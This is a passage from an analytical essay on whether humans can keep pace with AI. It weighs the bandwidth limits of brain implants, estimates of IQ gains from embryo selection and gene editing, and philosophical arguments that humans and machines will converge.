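Bandwidth is the number of bits of information a connection carries per second. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking one square from 1,024 equally likely squares conveys 10 bits, because ten such questions are enough to identify the square.

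Text conveys less information than its length suggests, because readers can guess much of it. After "elephan", for example, the next letter is almost certainly "t". An English character conveys about one bit on average, so an expert typist who produces 120 words a minute, at five characters a word, conveys about 10 bits per second. The table applies this method to reported speeds.

| Activity | Reported speed | Approximate bits per second |
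|---|---|---|
| Implant that decodes attempted handwriting (2021) | 90 characters a minute | 1.5 |
| Implant that decodes finger movements (Mass General Brigham) | 22 words a minute | 1.8 |
| Neuralink's fastest reported typing | 40 words a minute | 3.3 |
| Implant that decodes attempted speech (2023) | 62 words a minute | 5.2 |
| Expert typing by hand | 120 words a minute | 10 |
| Spoken presentation in English | 160 words a minute | 13 |
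| Reading non-fiction | 238 words a minute | 20 |

The reading speed comes from *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026), a review of what language does in people and in AI models. Other methods of counting give higher figures for natural language, about 39 bits per second for speech across 17 languages and 28 to 45 for reading. The table is therefore better for comparing activities than for finding their exact speeds, but every implant in it is slower than a good typist.

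Neuralink's figures for cursor control are higher, but they aren't directly comparable with figures for text. The company says that healthy people using a mouse average 8 to 10 bits per second, that several participants have reached this range, and that one, Nick, passed 10 in his first week. Such tests count each correct click as carrying the full information of a choice among equally likely targets, whereas the options in ordinary text are rarely equally likely. Results also vary with the test. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, mouse users reached only about 4.8 to 6.4 bits per second. Users of the Brainfingers, a headband that needs no surgery, reached less than 0.5, so implants are much faster than at least one non-surgical device.

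On the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Elon Musk*), Musk predicted that implant speeds would rise to 100 bits per second, then a thousand, and "maybe" a megabit within five years. A megabit per second is 100,000 times what the expert typist produces.

### Whether the limit is in the brain

Musk has said that people "have a bandwidth problem" because fingers are too slow, and that Neuralink's long-term purpose is a connection fast enough for symbiosis with AI. Zheng and Meister think he has misidentified the bottleneck. They estimate that deliberate human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second whatever part of the body performs it, while the senses take in about a billion.

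Their most interesting evidence comes from tasks that separate taking in information from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it. Identifying one arrangement out of all those possible takes about 65 bits. A record holder inspected the cube for about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second, even though the hands had little to do during that time. Competitors also tend to spend about as long looking as moving, which would be odd if their hands were the main limit on speed. A memory champion who learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards in under 13 seconds took in about 18 bits per second.

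The figure of 10 bits per second is an order-of-magnitude estimate. Zheng and Meister's list includes object recognition, which reaches 30 to 50 bits per second over half a second. But a limit of 50 would be much the same problem for Musk's plan as a limit of 10.

If the limit is in the brain, a faster connection would help only some people. A paralysed person who types at 2 bits per second has a lot to gain, because they think much faster than they can type. A healthy typist is already near the limit and would use only about 0.001 per cent of a one-megabit connection. Meister told Scientific American that Musk could communicate with a computer no faster through a brain connection than by telephone. A limit in the brain would also weaken the founders' hope that a faster connection would help people keep up with superintelligent AI.

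Sauerbrei and Pruszynski object that the estimate leaves out the unconscious control of movement. Staying upright on a rocking boat, for example, takes constant unconscious corrections, and they say this kind of control engages most of the neurons in the nervous system. Their objection seems right, and it matters for anyone building artificial limbs. But it does little to support the idea of faster thought, and Sauerbrei told the New York Times that he found the argument about conscious tasks convincing (Zimmer 2024).

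Matt Angle of Paradromics, who has a commercial interest in fast implants, gives another reply in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. He compares a BCI to a speed camera, which needs a sharp picture to read the few characters on a number plate. Similarly, a device may have to record an enormous amount of neural data to recover one simple decision. This is a good reason to add electrodes, but not a reason to expect more decisions per second.

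Angle also argues that people want more from a device than efficient commands. In a game where the player throws a ball into the left hoop on seeing a cat and the right hoop on seeing a dog, each decision is one bit of information. A paralysed player could say "left" and let a robot throw, but would miss most of what makes the game fun. Angle concludes that fast connections are worth building for sight, touch and control of one's own limbs. He still accepts that Zheng and Meister's figures seem to overturn the idea that BCIs will free the mind from a slow body.

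The doubt that is hardest to dismiss is Jiang's: all the estimates come from people using natural bodies, and the brain might contain a faster stream of plans or meanings that no existing task reveals. Nobody has measured such a stream. If it exists, a device that read it would also pick up many words that the brain prepares but the person never decides to say. A word counts as the user's own message only if they select or confirm it, and confirming takes time. The device would also record moods and half-formed reactions, and somebody would have to control that record.

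Jiang also points out that a few bits can convey a lot when both sides share a background, which might matter more for AI than the speed of the connection. For example, "The same as last week, but for six people" is enough to order a complicated dinner from someone who remembers the last one. An AI system with detailed information about its user could therefore do more with 10 bits per second than a stranger could, and this requires no implant.

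### Enhancement in healthy people

There is no good evidence that any implant has given a healthy person a cognitive ability above the normal range. The trials described above could not have provided it, because they recruit people with paralysis, ALS or similar conditions and measure how well the device compensates for lost abilities.

Nick's cursor speed is probably the closest to an exception, since it slightly exceeds the average that Neuralink gives for people using a mouse. But being above average doesn't mean it exceeds the normal range, and pointing faster doesn't improve memory or reasoning. Musk also says that later versions of Blindsight could let people see infrared, ultraviolet and radar. That would be enhancement, but only of the senses, and the basic version has not yet been tried in a person.

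Sumner Norman forecast that devices would restore functions and then create new ones. The results so far support only the first half of that forecast. Implants have brought cursor control up to roughly the ordinary level, and Zheng and Meister's estimate suggests that progress in deliberate output will flatten there. To show that progress continues past that level, researchers would have to compare how the same healthy people perform with implants and with a good keyboard, using the same AI system in both cases. Brain surgery would be hard to justify for that experiment while the expected gain is so small.

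## How far biology alone could enhance people

Biological enhancement might help people keep up with machines without merging with them. It is also further along commercially than cognitive implants for healthy people, since a few companies already rank couples' embryos by predicted intelligence. Selecting embryos this way would likely gain a few IQ points per child, and the children would take two decades to grow up.

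### How embryo selection works

Embryo selection means choosing among embryos from one couple by a genetic score for a trait. Clinics have long tested embryos for serious diseases that a single gene causes, such as Tay-Sachs. Intelligence is harder to predict, because thousands of genetic variants influence it, nearly all of them very slightly, and upbringing and chance matter too. The method has four steps:

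1. Researchers collect DNA and test results from hundreds of thousands of people. At each of many places where the genome commonly varies, they check whether people with one version do slightly better on average than people with another. This is a genome-wide association study.
2. They use the results to build a polygenic score. Each variant gets a weight, and a person's score is the sum of the weights multiplied by the number of copies they carry (0, 1 or 2). Two copies of a variant with a weight of 0.1 and one copy of a variant with a weight of −0.05 would together add 0.15.
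3. A couple goes through in vitro fertilisation (IVF). The clinic takes a few cells from each embryo and reads their DNA, and a company calculates the scores.
4. The clinic transfers the embryo with the highest score to the uterus.

The embryos differ because each gets a random half of each parent's DNA. Selection can only choose among them, so it cannot give a child a variant that neither parent carries.

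The expected gain, compared with picking one of the embryos at random, is:

gain = i(n) × r × s

Here i(n) is the expected value of the highest of n random draws from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For ten embryos it is about 1.54. The score's accuracy, r, is its correlation with the trait among siblings, and s is the standard deviation of the trait among siblings.

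The best-known calculation is in Shulman and Bostrom's *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). According to Interweave Consulting's *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), they used a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points among siblings. One way to reach that figure is to start with the population variance in IQ, which is 15², or 225. If genes account for half of that variance, and half of the genetic variance is between siblings, that leaves 56.25, whose square root is 7.5. If a genetic score predicted perfectly (r = 1), choosing the best of ten embryos would add 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points. Interweave Consulting compares this to the difference between a clerical and a professional job.

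### What today's scores can do

No perfect score exists, and the accuracy that companies and researchers report can mislead, because a score is usually better at comparing strangers than siblings. Suppose a variant is common in a region with good schools. An association study may give it a positive weight even if it has no effect on the brain. The weight will help predict which of two strangers does better on a test, but not which of two siblings does, since siblings grew up in the same place.

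*Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs* (Lin, Procopio and colleagues, 2025) measured how much accuracy polygenic scores lose when they are used to compare siblings instead of unrelated people. It used data from 3,306 pairs of non-identical British twins, who are as genetically similar as ordinary siblings but the same age, and 6,972 unrelated people. For general cognitive ability in adulthood, the score's correlation with test results was 0.30 among unrelated people and 0.15 within twin pairs. In childhood the figures were 0.20 and 0.12. The drop was much smaller for height, from 0.61 to 0.53 in adults.

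Using the figure of 0.15 in the formula requires a different s. Shulman and Bostrom's 7.5 points cover only the genetic differences between siblings, whereas Lin and colleagues compared scores with actual test results, which also reflect non-genetic differences. If siblings' IQs correlate at about 0.5, their actual results have a standard deviation of about 10.6 points within a family. Choosing the best of ten then gives a gain of 1.54 × 0.15 × 10.6, or about 2.4 points. Given the statistical uncertainty in the adult correlation alone, the gain could be anywhere from about 1 to 4 points.

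Nucleus Genomics, which Peter Thiel's Founders Fund backs, claims about three times as much. On 18 September 2026 it launched a set of models called Vitruvian, and its founder advertised "14 IQ points". Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) explains that this is the expected gap between the best and worst of ten embryos. The gain over an average embryo is half that, about 7 points. Nucleus says that its score accounts for about 19 per cent of the variance in cognitive ability between siblings, which implies a correlation, r, of √0.19, or about 0.436. With this value the formula gives 7.1 points, so the company's arithmetic is consistent, and its estimate differs from less optimistic ones because it uses a higher r.

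The table shows what each accuracy would imply for different numbers of embryos.

| Embryos | i(n) | Perfect score (r = 1, s = 7.5) | Accuracy from Lin and colleagues (r = 0.15, s = 10.6) | Accuracy that Nucleus claims (r = 0.436, s = 10.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 points | 0.9 points | 2.6 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.7 points | 1.8 points | 5.4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 points | 2.4 points | 7.1 points |
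| 20 | 1.87 | 14.0 points | 3.0 points | 8.6 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 points | 4.0 points | 11.6 points |

Each additional embryo adds less to the gain. Going from 10 embryos to 100 increases it by only about 60 per cent, and a typical IVF cycle produces about five viable embryos. Some of those will fail to implant, and the parents will then have to use one with a lower score, so real gains should be smaller than those in the table.

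Part of the gap between 0.15 and 0.436 comes from an adjustment for measurement error. Nucleus tested its score against a short verbal and numerical reasoning test. Short tests are noisy, which makes the relation between genes and ability look weaker than it is. The adjustment is reasonable in principle, since parents presumably care about ability rather than performance on one short test. But it can't explain most of the gap. For the adjustment alone to turn 0.15 into 0.436, nearly 90 per cent of the variation in Lin and colleagues' test results would have to be noise.

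A better score probably explains some of the rest. Lin and colleagues used weights from a study published in 2018, while Nucleus trained its model on association data from about 500,000 people. An earlier estimate, published in *Cell* in 2019, put the gain at about 2.5 points with five embryos and 3 with ten, according to Freedom Bunker. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, Gwern calculated an upper bound of 9 points for the best of ten embryos using common variants, so Nucleus claims to have already achieved most of that gain. The real gain from the newest scores could well lie between 2.4 and 7 points, but independent researchers would need to test the company's score on new families to find out.

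An average gain of 7 points would still leave the outcome for any one family very uncertain. By Nucleus's own accuracy figure, the higher-scoring of two embryos would become the more able adult about 64 per cent of the time. By Lin and colleagues' figure, this falls to 55 per cent, not much better than chance. This helps to explain why the National Advertising Division, an American advertising industry watchdog, recommended in September 2026 that Nucleus stop implying that it can accurately pick the smartest embryo. Nucleus said it would appeal.

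A small rise in average IQ would produce a proportionally larger rise in the number of exceptionally able people. About one person in 740 has an IQ above 145. If every couple picked the best of ten embryos and Nucleus were right about its accuracy, that number would more than triple. At the lower accuracy, it would rise by more than half. People who think a few outstanding researchers do most of the important research will find this the best argument for selection, but the gains depend on nearly all couples using IVF.

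### Where the companies and the law stand

Herasight, another company in Nucleus's market, screens embryos for IQ, height and longevity as well as disease (Stein, 2026, *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits*). Nucleus also offers screening for about 2,000 hereditary diseases, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*.

Doctors' organisations are much less keen on polygenic screening. In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded that clinics should not yet use it. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, points out that most of the data come from modelling rather than from births. After testing an embryo's DNA, a clinic would have to wait decades to check the resulting adult's abilities. The 2026 paper *PEStimate* lists critics' objections, including the low accuracy of the scores, the small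 number of embryos, and the impossibility of testing predictions by experiment.

The gains look modest for disease too. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening* (2026) applied breast cancer scores to embryos that couples were having tested for serious inherited conditions. The embryo that the score would favour and the one that standard quality grading would favour typically differed by only 10 to 12 points in score ranking, and nobody knows whether that would change a child's health. In *What's the use?*, Fletcher, Wu and Lu (2021) had already reached a similar conclusion with a theoretical model that predicted few benefits from selecting against traits that depend on many genes.

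The law on selection varies by country. *The new frontier in assisted reproduction* (2025) contrasts legal caution in Germany with enthusiasm for the technology in Israel and a liberal market in the United States. American companies can sell scores for intelligence even though professional bodies advise against using them.

### Repeating the selection in the laboratory

Choosing once from ten embryos runs into a limit, because even a perfect score can only find the best combination among those ten. Shulman and Bostrom therefore considered iterated embryo selection, which would compress several generations of selection into a few years. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* credits Shulman with first describing it in its current form in 2009. It would work as follows:

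1. Scientists score a set of embryos and select several of the best.
2. They take stem cells from these embryos and turn them into eggs and sperm, which Shulman and Bostrom thought might take six months or less.
3. They combine the new eggs and sperm to make new embryos.
4. They repeat the process until the genetic changes have accumulated, then transfer an embryo to a uterus.

If each round added 2.4 points, six rounds would add about 14 points in three years. At Nucleus's claimed accuracy, they would add about 43. Both figures are too high, because each round leaves less genetic variation to select from, and because the score's weights come from ordinary people and would probably become less reliable as the embryos became genetically less like them. Still, the calculation shows why advocates think the method could raise a trait by several standard deviations. *New Paper*, from MIRI, an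 institute that studies risks from advanced AI, treats the method as strategically important for making AI safe.

The main obstacle is the second step, turning human stem cells into eggs and sperm that reliably produce healthy children. An older forecast on the prediction site Metaculus, cited on the EA Forum, put the first such birth in the 2030s. Even after that, iterated selection would have to work several times in a row, and the cells could pick up harmful mutations in each round.

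Inbreeding is a second problem. If scientists crossed siblings, the embryos would often inherit two copies of the same harmful variant, one through each parent. Starting with many donors would avoid this, but the child would then be less closely related to the couple who raised it. With eight donors contributing equally, each would supply about an eighth of the child's DNA, whereas a parent usually supplies half. This might put off most customers, since many people who want a cleverer child also want the child to be genetically theirs.

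The child's immediate genetic parents would also be embryos that were never born. Sparrow (2013), in *In vitro eugenics*, calls the process the deliberate breeding of human beings in the laboratory. He notes that scientists might also use it for research, such as studying how genetic disorders pass down the generations.

### Editing many genes at once

Germline editing would change an embryo's DNA, and the child could pass the changes on to later generations. Unlike embryo selection, it could introduce a variant that neither parent has. Tools such as CRISPR alter the genome at a chosen place, which makes them promising for diseases caused by one faulty gene.

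Raising intelligence would take many genetic edits. If each edit added a tenth of an IQ point, a gain of ten points would take a hundred edits. If each edit also had a 1 per cent chance of causing a serious error, the embryo would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one serious error. Gene editing would have to become far more reliable before anyone could responsibly use it this way.

It is also hard to know which variants to edit. An association study can show that people with a certain variant do better on tests, but neighbouring stretches of DNA tend to be inherited together. The variant in the score may therefore have no effect itself and only mark a nearby one that does. This hardly matters for selection, since an embryo that inherits the marker usually inherits its neighbour too, but editing only such a marker would achieve nothing.

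The companies working on embryo editing in 2026 say they want to prevent disease. NPR visited one of them, Origin Genomics in New York, for *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026). The company tests its gene editors on stem cells from embryos donated by families with life-threatening genetic disorders. It is at an early stage, and NPR reports that using edited embryos to make babies is illegal in the United States. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui went to prison for three years after announcing in 2018 that he had used CRISPR to edit embryos that became babies.

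Another startup, Preventive, has raised $30 million. Its backers include Sam Altman, who also founded the brain-interface company Merge Labs. According to Bibaleze's *Otroci po naročilu*, Preventive's founder says the company does not currently plan to implant embryos and will publish its results before it considers clinical trials. The company has reportedly considered doing early research in countries with looser rules, such as the United Arab Emirates.

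Some people in the field want to go beyond disease. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes a June 2025 meeting in Berkeley of about 100 scientists, investors and prospective parents, where attendees showed open interest in engineering smarter and stronger people. The same technical progress would serve both aims, but a company that can safely correct one faulty gene will still be a long way from making a hundred beneficial changes in one embryo.

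### Drugs and brain stimulation for adults

Embryo selection can't enhance people who are already adults, and their present options are weaker. Doctors prescribe methylphenidate for attention disorders and modafinil for excessive sleepiness, and some healthy people take these drugs to concentrate or stay awake. In healthy, rested people, the average benefit on tests of attention and memory tends to be small. An effect of 0.2 standard deviations, which researchers conventionally call small, would equal 3 points on an IQ scale. That is about the same as the modest estimate for embryo selection, but the drug's effect wears off. The drugs can also disturb sleep, which may outweigh the benefit.

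Noninvasive brain stimulation sends a weak electric current or magnetic pulses through the skull to change how readily neurons fire. Results in healthy people vary widely between studies, and people who improve at a practised task often do no better at a different one. Neither drugs nor stimulation has produced a large and lasting improvement in general ability.

### Objections to genetic enhancement

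The estimate of 2.4 points already accounts for the loss of accuracy within families, so subtracting it again would count it twice. King's College London's *What do polygenic scores really predict* defends scores that reflect family background as useful for many kinds of prediction, but accepts that embryo selection depends on accuracy within families. The loss of accuracy is therefore a stronger objection to companies that quote the higher accuracy figure for unrelated people than to Nucleus, which at least tested its score on siblings.

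A harder problem is that most people in the association studies have European ancestors. *Prenatal genomics and autism* (2026) explains that scores become less accurate when companies apply them to other groups. Inheritance patterns differ between populations, so a marker that is inherited with a variant affecting the trait in one population may not be in another. Larger and more diverse studies should help, but until researchers carry them out, couples of non-European ancestry would get less for the same money.

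A single gene often affects several traits. A variant that slightly raises test scores might also raise the risk of some illness, so parents who select for higher scores would also get the higher risk. Companies can score embryos on many traits together and let parents weigh them all, which helps up to a point but weakens selection on each trait. If parents give equal weight to four unrelated traits, the expected gain in each is half what it would be if they selected for that trait alone, so 2.4 IQ points would become 1.2. Scoring many traits also can't account for side effects that nobody has measured.

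IQ is also a narrow target. The test that Nucleus used covers verbal and numerical reasoning and leaves out patience, originality, kindness and most of what people mean by good judgement. Test scores have some meaning, though imperfect, because they correlate with success at school and in many jobs. But higher scores wouldn't show that genetic enhancement had made people wiser.

It is harder to say how far the effects would add up. Lin and colleagues found no sign that their score predicted differently at the high and low ends of its range, which is mildly reassuring. A single round of selection stays within that range, since any of the ten embryos could have been born to the same couple anyway. Iterated selection and mass editing would go far outside it. Farmers have bred chickens several times heavier than their ancestors, so large changes are possible, but many of those birds have leg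 and heart problems. Something similar could happen to people with thousands of variants that rarely occur together, and nobody could find out without creating some such people.

### The delay of one generation

All of these genetic methods require waiting for a child to grow up, and better technology would do little to shorten that wait. If parents choose an embryo in late 2026, the child will be born in 2027 and will probably start adult work between about 2047 and 2052. Research careers tend to start towards the end of that range. Iterated selection would first add several years in the laboratory, on top of the time needed to make the method work.

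Selection also changes only the children of those who use it. Even if it became popular immediately, most working adults in 2050 would have been born without it. Public attitudes may slow it further. In surveys cited on the EA Forum, 13 to 28 per cent of people approved of testing embryos for intelligence. However, Shulman and Bostrom note that support for IVF was similarly low before the first IVF baby was born in 1978 and rose sharply afterwards.

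Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection on its own to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the following fifty years. Given the current accuracy of genetic prediction, that still seems about right, though perhaps a slight overestimate. Developers can replace an AI system within months and run the new one on every machine they own, whereas each improvement in embryo selection affects adults only after the selected children grow up.

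## The argument that humans and machines will converge

Most people who expect humans and machines to converge put little weight on genetics. They expect people to keep up with AI by adding machines to themselves, so that progress in AI is also progress in people. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems will pass human ability.
2. Enhancement can raise people far enough to match them.
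3. People will adopt this enhancement, by choice or because competition forces them to.
4. The most capable enhancements are nonbiological, so the human share of an enhanced person will shrink.
5. Therefore humans and machines will become one kind.

The conclusion doesn't follow as the argument stands, because none of the four premises rules out machines without a human part. The premises still matter, because if they were true, people would change enormously even if some machines remained separate.

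### Where the premises come from

The roboticist Hans Moravec combined many of these ideas in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He described intelligent machines as humanity's offspring and imagined a robot surgeon replacing a patient's brain with a computer simulation, layer by layer, while the patient stayed awake. But he did not expect such uploading to let people keep up with machines. In later writing he argued that uploads would probably arrive after AI. Human minds evolved for a physical world, so an upload would lose to minds designed for computers unless it became very unlike a human.

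Kurzweil attached dates to the idea. Merging is "the essence of the Singularity", according to the jacket of his *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). The Singularity is his name for an era in which intelligence becomes mostly nonbiological and vastly more powerful. In 2005 he expected human-level AI by 2030. His 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, gives 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the Singularity, so he has barely changed his dates in nineteen years, and neither date has arrived. For linking brains to machines, he recommended nanobots in *Response to Stephen Hawking* (2001). These robots would be tiny enough to work among the neurons and communicate with them wirelessly, without surgery. No such device exists a quarter of a century later.

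The most careful statement comes from Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*. He asks what place people would have in a world with machines more intelligent than any human, and finds four options:

1. Extinction, in which people die out.
2. Isolation, in which people live apart from the machines, perhaps in a virtual world of their own.
3. Inferiority, in which people share a world with the machines but as lesser beings.
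4. Integration, in which people become superintelligent themselves.

Chalmers favours the fourth option, integration, by elimination. Extinction is plainly bad. Isolation would cut people off from progress elsewhere. Inferiority may be unworkable because the machines would run enormously faster than we do, and it also threatens to make our lives less significant. Even if the machines cared about our happiness above everything else, he would much rather be their peer.

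This reasoning is about which outcome people should want, so it gives little reason to predict that they will get it. The options also don't exclude one another, since some people could integrate while others lived apart or as inferiors. And inferiority may be less bad than Chalmers suggests. Most of us already live among people who are much better than we are at mathematics, music or medicine, and this doesn't usually make our lives feel meaningless. A gap as wide as the one he has in mind would be different, but not obviously worse than giving up one's brain.

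### Whether AI will pass human ability

Chalmers supports the first premise with an argument from brain emulation, which means simulating a brain closely enough to reproduce roughly how it makes a person behave. He argues that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to emulate it, which would give them a human-level AI system. Engineers could then improve the system by methods that don't work on brains. He allowed that this might take centuries, and said in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades.

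Some philosophers reply that an emulation would not really think or be conscious. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone. That seems right here, because a machine that designs better machines than people can will change the world whether or not it is conscious. Whether an emulation is conscious still matters a great deal to anyone who plans to become one.

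The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of improvements can approach a limit. If the first generation of machines gains 10 units of ability and each later generation gains half as much as the one before, the total gain never exceeds 20. Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, answers that his argument defines each step as an increase of at least some fixed size. This answers the objection logically but leaves open whether steps of that size will keep coming. The level of the limit matters for convergence. If machines levelled off only slightly above the best humans, the first premise would be true, and the second would become much easier to satisfy.

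The first premise is probably the least doubtful of the four. Developers are making progress by training AI systems, so the premise does not depend on brain emulation, which nobody has achieved for a human.

### Whether people can keep up

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the second premise. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare enhanced people to cyborg horses. An engineer could in principle build a cyborg horse as fast as a racing car, but nobody could have built one in 1908 that competed with the Ford Model T, even with a head start of two to twenty years. By the time people know how to rebuild a horse that well, they have had fast cars for a long time.

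The analogy is about the order in which technologies arrive. A car designer can start from nothing and choose any engine that works, whereas somebody upgrading a horse has to keep the animal alive and fit every new part to organs that evolved for other purposes. Somebody upgrading a brain faces the same constraints. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that screens can already deliver information from the internet to the brain. To improve on a screen, an implant would have to connect with a person's existing beliefs and skills in the right way, and scientists are far from knowing how the brain stores these.

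The science writer John Horgan makes a similar complaint in Scientific American's *Do We Need Brain Implants to Keep Up with Robots?* The neuroscientist Christof Koch had called for a crash programme to develop brain implants so that people could keep up with AI. Horgan replied that this would require cracking the neural code, the rules by which the brain's activity represents perceptions, memories and decisions. Koch had once told him that there may be no universal code, and that the code for hearing differs from the one for smell.

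The horse comparison leaves out two differences. Horses had no say in whether anyone built cars, but people can slow AI down, as Yudkowsky and Soares want. They also favour enhancing people, hoping that smarter people could help find a way out of the danger rather than compete with superintelligence. The second difference is more useful to believers in convergence. Better cars don't make a horse faster, but someone who works with an AI system gets some benefit from each better model.

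### How fast each side is improving

Suppose people start out k times as capable as machines at some kind of work. Machine ability doubles every d years and human ability every h years, where h is larger than d. The machines catch up after:

time = log₂(k) ÷ (1/d − 1/h)

If people start 16 times ahead, machines double in ability every year and people double every ten years, machines catch up in 4 ÷ 0.9, or about 4.4, years. If an enhancement suddenly made people four times as capable, their lead would grow to 64 times and machines would need about 6.7 years. Such an enhancement is far beyond anything now in prospect, yet it would add only a little over two years. The numbers are invented and ability has no agreed unit, but with other numbers and units a single enhancement would still only delay the point at which machines catch up. To stay level, people would have to keep improving as fast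 as machines do.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of a software company with several hundred engineers, gives some idea of how fast AI moves in practice. Anthropic released three frontier models between September 2025 and February 2026, about one every three months. The software company labels code changes that it attributes to AI. Few changes had this label before June 2025, and about 90 per cent had it by April 2026. That measures how much the engineers relied on AI, which is not quite the same as the AI's ability, but nothing in human biology changes at a comparable rate.

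The economist Robin Hanson suggested that people are becoming more intelligent too. Average IQ scores rose by about three points a decade over much of the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect. Chalmers replied that this would add only about 90 points in 300 years. People would then be more intelligent than anyone alive today but still far short of superintelligence, which he defines as intelligence as far above that of the best humans as theirs is above a mouse's. The rise in scores has also stalled or reversed in some countries.

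Kurzweil was equally dismissive of genetic engineering as a way to keep up with computers. He was replying to newspaper reports that the physicist Stephen Hawking wanted people to change their DNA to stay ahead of machines. According to *Hawking misquoted on computers taking over*, Hawking had recommended direct links to the brain, with genetic engineering only in the longer term. Kurzweil agreed about the links. He called genetic engineering through birth "absurdly slow" and thought that changing the genes of adults would fail too, because any brain built from DNA uses slow electrochemical signals. He said electronic circuits were 100 million times as fast as the connections between neurons. A system with faster parts does not necessarily think faster, but the difference suggests that machines have more room to improve.

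Much then depends on when AI becomes transformative, meaning that it changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The table compares three dates.

| Transformative AI arrives in | Age of a child from an embryo chosen in late 2026 | Years since Neuralink's first human implant | Rise in average IQ since 2026, if the Flynn effect continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2 or 3 | 6 | 1 point |
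| 2040 | 12 or 13 | 16 | 4 points |
| 2050 | 22 or 23 | 26 | 7 points |

If advanced AI arrives in 2030, the second premise is false for every method that changes the brain. Children born through embryo selection would still be toddlers, and implants that now restore cursor control would have to improve reasoning within four years. The only enhancement available in time would be using AI through screens, keyboards and voice.

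Someone who expects advanced AI to arrive in 2050 can be more hopeful. Implants would have had a quarter of a century to develop, and the first children selected as embryos would be starting work, though with an advantage of only a few IQ points. A forecaster who expects AI to take that long probably also expects it to improve more slowly, which would help people keep up for longer. This makes it plausible that some people could match AI when it arrives, but it does not show that they could still match it ten years later.

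Chalmers mentions a way around the problem of timing. If their designers had made them value our enhancement, machines might pass us first and then enhance us so that we could catch up. But this works only if the machines already value what is good for us, so it cannot be how people first make them safe.

### Whether people would adopt enhancement

Kurzweil acknowledges in Edge's *The Singularity* that "a lot of people say that they just want to stay a biological person", which he regards as nostalgia for what humans used to be. Low approval of testing embryos for intelligence suggests that this nostalgia is common, but approval of IVF also started low, so this is weak evidence about attitudes in 2050. People may also judge a brain operation more harshly than an embryo test, or less harshly because the patient can consent.

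Coupling has spread much faster, which shows how competition can drive adoption even without enthusiasm. He and colleagues report that more than 70 per cent of software developers said in 2026 that they used AI daily. The e-commerce company Shopify declared effective use of AI "a fundamental expectation" of every employee, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase fired engineers who did not adopt the tools. An engineer who dislikes AI may therefore use it to keep a job.

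Adoption was still not universal, even where conditions favoured it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, engineers had free, unlimited access to AI tools, and the chief technology officer had publicly set a goal of doubling output. Of the 564 developers in the main analysis, 113 never used either of the two tools the researchers tracked. Some may have left before the tools arrived, and others may have used different ones.

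Using a coding tool also takes little commitment, since the user can close it at the end of the day. Brain surgery carries medical risk and is hard to undo, and early implants soon become obsolete. So the adoption of chatbots is good evidence that people will accept coupling under pressure, but not that they will accept incorporation.

The pressure to enhance also depends on the second premise. An employer has reason to prefer an enhanced worker to an ordinary one only if the enhanced worker is a better choice than a machine alone. Suppose a bank needs to assess loans. If an analyst with an implant does the job better than both an ordinary analyst and an AI system, other analysts will feel pressure to get the implant. If the AI system does the job best and costs less, the bank has no reason to employ an analyst, with or without an implant. Competition could therefore push people towards merging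 with machines for a while and later exclude them from the work altogether.

### Why the human part might become a burden

If the brain stays the same while the machine attached to it grows more powerful, the brain's share of their total processing power falls. Suppose the two start with equal power and the machine's power doubles every two years. The brain supplies about 0.1 per cent of the total after 20 years, and less than 0.001 per cent after 34.

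Kurzweil accepted in 2001 that linking brains to computers would let people keep pace with AI for only "a couple of additional decades", until around the middle of the century. He credited Moravec with the point that a hybrid brain would end up "99.999…% nonbiological", which would make the biological portion "pretty trivial". The AI researcher Hugo de Garis argued in his 2005 book *The Artilect War* that merging would be pointless because the hybrid would hardly differ from a pure machine. Chalmers thinks that to match nonbiological systems we will probably have to dispense with "our biological core entirely".

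However, a brain that supplied only 0.001 per cent of the computation might still choose the goals and leave everything else to the machine, much as a ship's captain decides where the ship goes despite making up a tiny fraction of its mass. The structure of the added part may also matter. An extension that was structured like the brain and grew into it slowly might preserve a person's values better than a link to software that works in a completely different way.

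The stronger conclusion, that people will drop out, depends on niplav's point that the worse partner limits what a pair can do, which we can call the bottleneck argument. Suppose a project takes ten hours, with a machine doing nine and a person insisting on doing one. If the machine becomes 100 times faster, its nine hours shrink to about five minutes, but the person still needs an hour, so the pair finishes in about 65 minutes. A rival that lets the machine do everything finishes in six. Speeding up the pair's machine further would save at most about five more minutes.

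A fully automated rival will outcompete a person working with a machine only if three conditions hold. The machine must do the person's share of the work at least as well, including judging what is worth doing. Customers must not care whether a person took part. The law must also allow the work to be done without a person. A court, for instance, could try cases faster without human judges, but most people would not consider speed a sufficient reason to remove them. The argument is therefore strongest for work where people want only speed and accuracy, such as trading shares or testing software.

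### What happens when people and AI work together

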